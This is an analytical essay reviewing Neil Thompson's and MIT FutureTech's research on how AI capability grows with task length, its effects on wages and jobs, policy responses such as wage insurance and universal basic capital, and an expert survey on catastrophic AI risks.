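log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and β is the slope. In the first version, the slope was a fairly flat −0.31. Mertens and colleagues got −1.08 when they re-analysed METR's 2025 data on research and software tasks. The table shows what each slope implies for a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

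| Task length | Success on the flat curve (−0.31) | Success on the steep curve (−1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 67% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 52% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 45% | 15% |

If models improve until they handle ten-hour tasks as well as they used to handle one-hour tasks, success on ten-hour tasks rises from 52% to 60% on the flat curve and from 34% to 60% on the steep curve. With a slope of −5, it would rise from 1% to 60%, a crashing wave that would give almost no warning to people who had only ever seen AI fail at their work.

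Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, as a rising tide implies. But larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. This complicates Thompson's emphasis on computing power, since size alone doesn't seem to explain the progress on long tasks.

In the first version, Mertens and colleagues projected that by 2029 AI would complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 80 to 95% of the time. For tasks of a few hours, the success rate would be close to 90%. Near-perfect results, or similar success at a higher standard, would take several more years. They call the projection an upper bound because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace, and rising costs may slow it. The faster fall in pretraining loss during 2026 suggests progress could also speed up.

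### Why METR's results look different

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that AI *time horizons* were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes 50% of the time. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

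Mertens and colleagues had found almost the same pace, a doubling every 3.8 months, but they describe the change as gradual. At either rate, the length of the tasks AI can handle grows tenfold in about a year. That adds 8 percentage points to the success rate on ten-hour tasks on the flat curve in the table, and 26 on the steep curve. They warn that when a curve is nearly flat, the doubling time can be very short even though AI automates hardly any more work. They prefer to track success rates, which rose by 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

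A flat curve also makes the time horizon very sensitive to how good the work must be to pass. The best models of mid-2024 had a horizon of about three hours by the survey's minimal standard, but only nine minutes if the work had to be of average quality. METR's 2025 estimate for models of that period was 8 to 15 minutes.

It is less clear why the slopes differ. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the kind of task matters. METR's tasks have definite right answers, so one bad step can ruin a long piece of work, while a manager may accept a report with a weak paragraph. Subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the survey's slope for computing and mathematical occupations was −0.25, even flatter than the average.

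The survey's format probably explains part of the fitted curve's flatness. The examples were about 150 words long and supplied all the necessary information, and the models could write at most 700 words in reply. A week-long project loses much of its difficulty when it is made to fit this format. The graders' estimates of task length must also involve a lot of guesswork, and random error in those estimates flattens the curve.

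The reassurance that Thompson draws from the study has a more basic problem. At Brookings he compared workers to people on a beach, who can see whether the water has reached their ankles or their waist and plan accordingly. But the average over thousands of tasks would rise smoothly even if AI mastered each task suddenly, at different times. Thompson and Saccocio note that a two-thirds success rate could mean that AI does some tasks reliably and others badly. When Mertens and colleagues looked at 22 groups of occupations separately, only about a quarter had a slope clearly different from zero. Some of the groups were too small to reveal much, however. The legal group had 250 evaluations, and its estimate is compatible with a slope twice as steep as the average. The survey also has only one or two examples of each task, so it can't follow a single task over time. It makes a good case for a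 rising tide across broad groups of occupations, but a weaker one for any particular worker.

### From tasks to whole jobs

Even a 90% success rate on tasks would leave AI well short of doing whole jobs. If a project has ten tasks and AI has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time, unless somebody catches the errors. MIT FutureTech's spring 2026 announcement of the study, *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake*, reports that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

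The survey also excludes the 37% of O*NET tasks that GPT-4 screened out, many of them physical. In a real office, somebody also has to collect the information that the models were given in the survey, and collecting it may be expensive or restricted by regulations.

Graders may also have missed errors, which would make the success rates too high. They judged whether a manager would accept an answer, and a manager might well accept a fluent one that contains an invented fact. The team tried to weed out careless graders and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected, but a careful grader can still overlook a plausible mistake. Other features of the survey make the rates too low as a guide to the present, because its newest models date from August 2025 and all the models worked from one standard prompt, whereas a firm can refine its instructions.

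### Why adoption starts slowly

Firms that adopt AI often do worse before they do better. Thompson cited research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, which found that manufacturers' inventories rose and their productivity fell after they introduced AI, before the firms recovered. AI had disrupted processes that these firms had spent years optimising. FutureTech has found a similar "J-curve" among non-technology companies in the S&P 500, whose profit margins do not rise at first and may dip, but turn positive once AI is deeply embedded. Some of that recovery may arise because firms that are doing well have more reason to continue with AI.

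AI can speed up a task without making the firm more productive. Thompson said that programmers often write code much faster with AI, but their colleagues then spend longer reviewing it. He thought such gains and losses had roughly cancelled out so far, which would explain why the evidence for productivity gains is weak. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* is somewhat more positive about gains within firms, and finds that firms have so far adjusted mostly by reallocating tasks, without displacing workers on a large scale.

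Thompson expects the balance to improve as firms learn to keep the benefits and reduce the extra work. In June 2026 he said that "a year or so ago" he had been more pessimistic about adoption than most people, and that he was now "a little more optimistic" than they were. The public mood had soured in the meantime, so the remark doesn't show how far his own forecast had moved. He still expected adoption to be slower than technology companies were predicting. In an October interview, *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026), he was still explaining why adoption lagged behind what AI could do.

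## Who gains from AI, and what governments should measure and do

Even slow adoption of AI changes what people's work is worth. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on workers depends on which of their tasks are automated. If automation removes the tasks that need the most training, more people can do what remains, so the occupation grows and its wages fall relative to others. Removing the simplest tasks makes the job harder to enter, so fewer people do it and they earn more.

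Thompson illustrated both cases at Brookings. Knowing the streets used to be the most expert part of driving a taxi, and drivers of London's black cabs still spend years memorising them for a test known as the Knowledge. Satellite navigation automated this expertise, and taxi drivers' relative wages fell while their numbers rose sharply. However, ride-hailing apps spread at about the same time and also made it easier to become a driver. Proofreaders lost spell-checking, the least expert part of their work, but still improved a text's argument and structure. Demand for them fell, but those who remained earned more relative to other workers.

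### What four decades of US jobs show

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and Thompson build their model on two assumptions. The first is that tasks can be ranked by the expertise they require, and a worker can do every task up to their own level and none above it. The second is that the tasks in a job can't be divided among workers, so whoever holds the job must do everything that machines don't.

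To test the model, they needed a measure of expertise that works for both plumbing and ornithology, so they based it on the wording of official task descriptions. A word indicates expertise if it is rare in ordinary use and has low *entropy*, meaning it appears in only a few fields. A word spread evenly over eight fields has an entropy of three bits, while one confined to a single field has zero. By this measure, "escrow" would probably count as an expert word and "carry" would not.

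Autor and Thompson then compared the tasks in the Labor Department's 1977 job dictionary with those in its 2018 successor, O*NET. The two sources rarely describe a task in the same words, so software converted each description into a point, with similar meanings close together. Tasks with no close match had disappeared or were new. They matched these changes to wages and employment in 303 occupations in 1980 and 2018.

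*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), an essay for general readers, summarises the results. Occupations that need one standard deviation more expertise pay 16 to 31% more, after accounting for education and type of occupation. When an occupation's required expertise rises by one standard deviation, its wages rise by 18% and employment tends to fall. The number of tasks has a separate effect, with occupations growing when they gain tasks and shrinking when they lose them.

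Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving, whereas inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking after losing pricing and tracking.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| US employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| US employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
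| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

It isn't obvious which group gained. Multiplying pay by employment gives a rough hourly wage bill, which fell about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. Half a million accounting jobs disappeared, which would raise average pay if the lowest-paid clerks left first. The growth of online shopping also increased demand for warehouse staff, regardless of the skills the job required.

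The fall in accounting jobs is harder to explain than the rise in inventory jobs, because anyone who could do the hard part of the work before could still do it afterwards. Perhaps some clerks had been good at the easy part but weak at the hard part. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the remaining clerks may also have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

The correlation over 38 years could also arise because people describe well-paid jobs in grander language. Autor and Thompson partly address this by calculating how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The calculated changes predicted the later changes in both expertise and wages. This is good evidence that the kind of task matters, but the 18% figure is still not an estimate of what would happen to a particular worker.

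### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

Earlier software followed explicit rules, so it could not do work that people can do but can't fully explain. AI learns from examples, so it can do some of this work too. It may therefore automate both the expert and the inexpert tasks in the same job.

Autor and Thompson expect AI's effects to vary by worker. Senior programmers' pay should rise because AI takes over routine code and leaves them the design work. Writing working code was the expert task for junior programmers, so now that AI can do it, entry-level pay should fall and more people may enter the field. In health care, AI diagnosis could reduce doctors' wages and let nurses do more, if regulators allow it.

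Early evidence on young workers does not fit the prediction about entry very well. If AI were mainly lowering the barrier to entry, one would expect more beginners. The economist J.C. Punongbayan's Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a Stanford study of US payrolls up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers in less exposed jobs, largely because employers hired fewer of them. The Stanford researchers call this finding descriptive, and it covers many occupations besides programming.

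The theory is also in some tension with Thompson's finding that AI improves like a rising tide. That study compared tasks of different lengths, but if AI also improves evenly across expert and inexpert tasks, the average expertise of the remaining work need not change, and the theory predicts little about wages. Workers would still lose tasks, which in the historical data means fewer jobs. The theory is most useful if AI takes one kind of task well before the other, as happened in Amazon's warehouses, where software first took over the thinking. Robots are now taking over the physical work, which may make the remaining jobs more expert again.

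New kinds of work could make up for the losses. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But Autor and Thompson warn that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not those whose expertise has lost its value. They are "highly confident" that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

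### If income shifts to the owners of capital

In the short run, Thompson expects AI to raise some wages and lower others, without systematically favouring high or low earners. In the longer run, he worries that machines will do more of the work and their owners will collect the income. Workers receive about 60% of the value that industrialised economies produce. Wages differ a lot, but wage inequality is limited because each person has only their own labour to sell, whereas there is no such limit on how much capital a person can own.

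Thompson told Brookings that he was more open to guaranteed wealth than to guaranteed income. If the government sends everyone a monthly cheque not backed by assets, he argued, the people who own most of the economy will probably also gain the political power to cut the payments. A stake in the assets, for example through a sovereign wealth fund, might be harder to take away, and he thought distributing the ownership would be better still.

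Autor and Thompson call this *universal basic capital*. Everyone would receive a substantial stake from birth, with voting rights as well as dividends, and rules would stop people from immediately selling their stakes to wealthy buyers. They want experiments to start now because a scheme that began with newborns would take decades to spread ownership widely.

The political argument seems only partly right. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap. So a collective fund doesn't remove the political risk. Individual shares would be safer from governments, but people who need money will want to sell them. The scheme would also have to be very large. At a 4% return, paying each of roughly 270 million US adults $10,000 a year would take $250,000 per person, or about $67 trillion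 in total, roughly twice the country's annual output.

Autor and Thompson recommend wage insurance for people who lose their jobs sooner. It pays part of the difference in wages when a displaced worker accepts a lower-paid job. They cite Hyman, Kovak and Leive's study of a US programme that covered half the difference for workers displaced by trade. Eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. The programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. This is much stronger evidence than anyone has for universal basic capital, although it comes from a period when displaced workers had other jobs to move to.

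### Cities that depend on one service

Autor and Thompson concede that these policies would do nothing for most of the world's workers. Thompson said at Brookings that he was particularly worried about places that have specialised in a narrow service, such as answering customers' questions in English. A large economy can move people into other work, but a city where many people do the same job has fewer options. He compared the danger to the hollowing out of some US industrial cities.

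Call centres are the obvious place to look for AI's effect on jobs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts global call-centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, most steeply in the most recent one, and in no other quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other white-collar employment until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or declined while other white-collar employment kept growing.

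Outsourcing looks healthier in the Philippines. The Straits Times reports that contact centres and business-process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million. The figures come from the industry's own association, which has also cut its best-case target for the wider outsourcing sector in 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI may help offshore workers by making language less of a barrier to trade.

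These numbers are compatible. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries, so the Philippines may have gained a larger share of a shrinking industry. The Philippine total for 2025 also predates the steepest part of the global decline. A fall of 5.3% over more than two years is not yet the sudden collapse Thompson fears, but national and global totals can't show what is happening in a particular city.

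The figures on where workers go next support him more directly. In the middle-income countries, 10.8% of the call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Growth elsewhere in the economy doesn't help these workers much if they can't get the better jobs.

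### Regulating for the trend

When the moderator at Brookings asked how slow-moving regulators could keep up with AI, Thompson said they mostly shouldn't try to respond in real time. He said they should work out where the technology is heading and write laws for that, so that they don't regulate "somebody's anecdote about what AI was like two years ago".

Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, two years later a developer can match a model at that threshold with one eighth of the compute, and the law won't cover the new model. Legislators who know the trend can write a threshold that falls over time.

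In November 2026 Thompson and Saccocio added that policymakers should track AI's cost and reliability as well as its capabilities. For example, a labour ministry that wants to know when insurers will use AI to process claims needs to know the full cost of processing a claim to an acceptable standard with AI. A statistics office could collect such figures for a sample of common tasks, much as it collects prices. The idea is a good one, though Thompson has a stake in it because his group produces this kind of research.

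However, trends can break. The moderator suggested rules that could accommodate several possible futures. Thompson answered "not even necessarily multiple pathways" and gave as an example his projection that scaling will become unsustainably expensive within three to seven years. This was a poor example because his 2020 estimates greatly understated how much developers would spend on compute, and pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than the earlier trend implied. A government that had relied on the 2020 paper might have prepared for stagnation.

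With Autor, he argues more cautiously that governments need policies that work across very different scenarios. That seems right for AI regulation too. A law can start from a forecast and require officials to re-estimate the trend every year, with stricter rules if progress exceeds a stated range. Measurement is then useful even if the forecast is wrong, because officials find out early.

Thompson has given this kind of advice for some time. Georgetown Public Policy Review's *Dr. Neil Thompson* lists an earlier two-part article, *America's lead in advanced computing is almost gone*. It argues that the US had long led in using advanced computing, in areas from weather simulation to drug discovery, and that American businesses were losing the advantage this gave them. The second part covers the semiconductors these systems depend on. How much of a lead remains depends on what one counts, since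 NVIDIA, an American company, dominates AI chips but relies heavily on factories in Taiwan.

Thompson has also advised government on the future of Moore's law and served on National Academies panels on transformational technologies and scientific reliability, according to his profile at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. MIT FutureTech reports that the bipartisan House task force on AI cited the group's research in its policy recommendations.

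### Monopoly and national competition

Thompson expects AI to create monopolies in some industries. He gave the example of a company with the best model for reading X-rays. The company attracts the most customers, whose data improves the model, which attracts still more customers. He doesn't expect this in every industry. A supermarket chain may benefit from better data, but people will still use the shop two minutes away.

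His work on meek models suggests that even the X-ray monopoly might weaken. If errors fall with the square root of the amount of data, a company with 100 times as much data as its rival makes a tenth as many errors, say 0.5% against 5%, and hospitals would care about that difference. Once both companies have 100 times more data, the rates fall to 0.05% and 0.5%, and price or service may matter more. But the rival could go out of business before then.

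One remedy Thompson mentioned, inspired by telecommunications, was to require that several companies have access to the same model. He did not recommend it, because such measures could be very disruptive, and said he felt "very unsure" which option was best.

Thompson was also unsure whether the US government should take stakes in AI companies to compete with China, and wanted to know how large an advantage this would bring. Other factors in national security would outweigh a 1% difference between the two countries' systems, but a 50% difference would matter a great deal. Meek models should narrow the gap on many tasks, though perhaps not in military strategy. This is a sensible way to frame the decision, but somebody would have to measure the gap in military uses, where both countries have good reason to hide their results.

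### What 272 experts said about catastrophic risk

Thompson's most urgent argument for regulation comes from a FutureTech survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. After each round they saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

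The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

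They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no measures against AI risks beyond their existing practices. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
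|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. With mitigations, all 24 still had at least a 5% probability, and environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stayed above 10%. Thompson called the estimates incredibly worrying, according to the University of Queensland (2026).

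At Brookings he described them as significant chances of "a million people dying, $100 billion in damages", but the survey's definition joins the two with "or". Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an event could meet the financial threshold and still be far less severe than a million deaths. The results don't split each probability between the two kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that the 18 risks are probably correlated, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent, a calculation that would give at least an 85% chance of some catastrophe.

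The panel may also be more worried than experts in general. Some participants nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed the survey. Research on long-range forecasting has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event that would kill around 800 million people. The survey is good evidence that many specialists are seriously concerned. Its percentages are too rough to use in a cost-benefit calculation, and its questions did not cover which mitigations would work.

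The experts thought that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, but that governments and the developers of general-purpose models had the most responsibility for reducing the risks. Yet Thompson told Brookings that model developers have a lot of bargaining power, and that their contracts usually leave the risk with customers. He expects standards to emerge over the next five years or so, which would reassure businesses and give their insurers something to check. Standards should work well for common errors, which insurers can count and price, but will help less with the catastrophes in the survey, for which insurers have no claims history.
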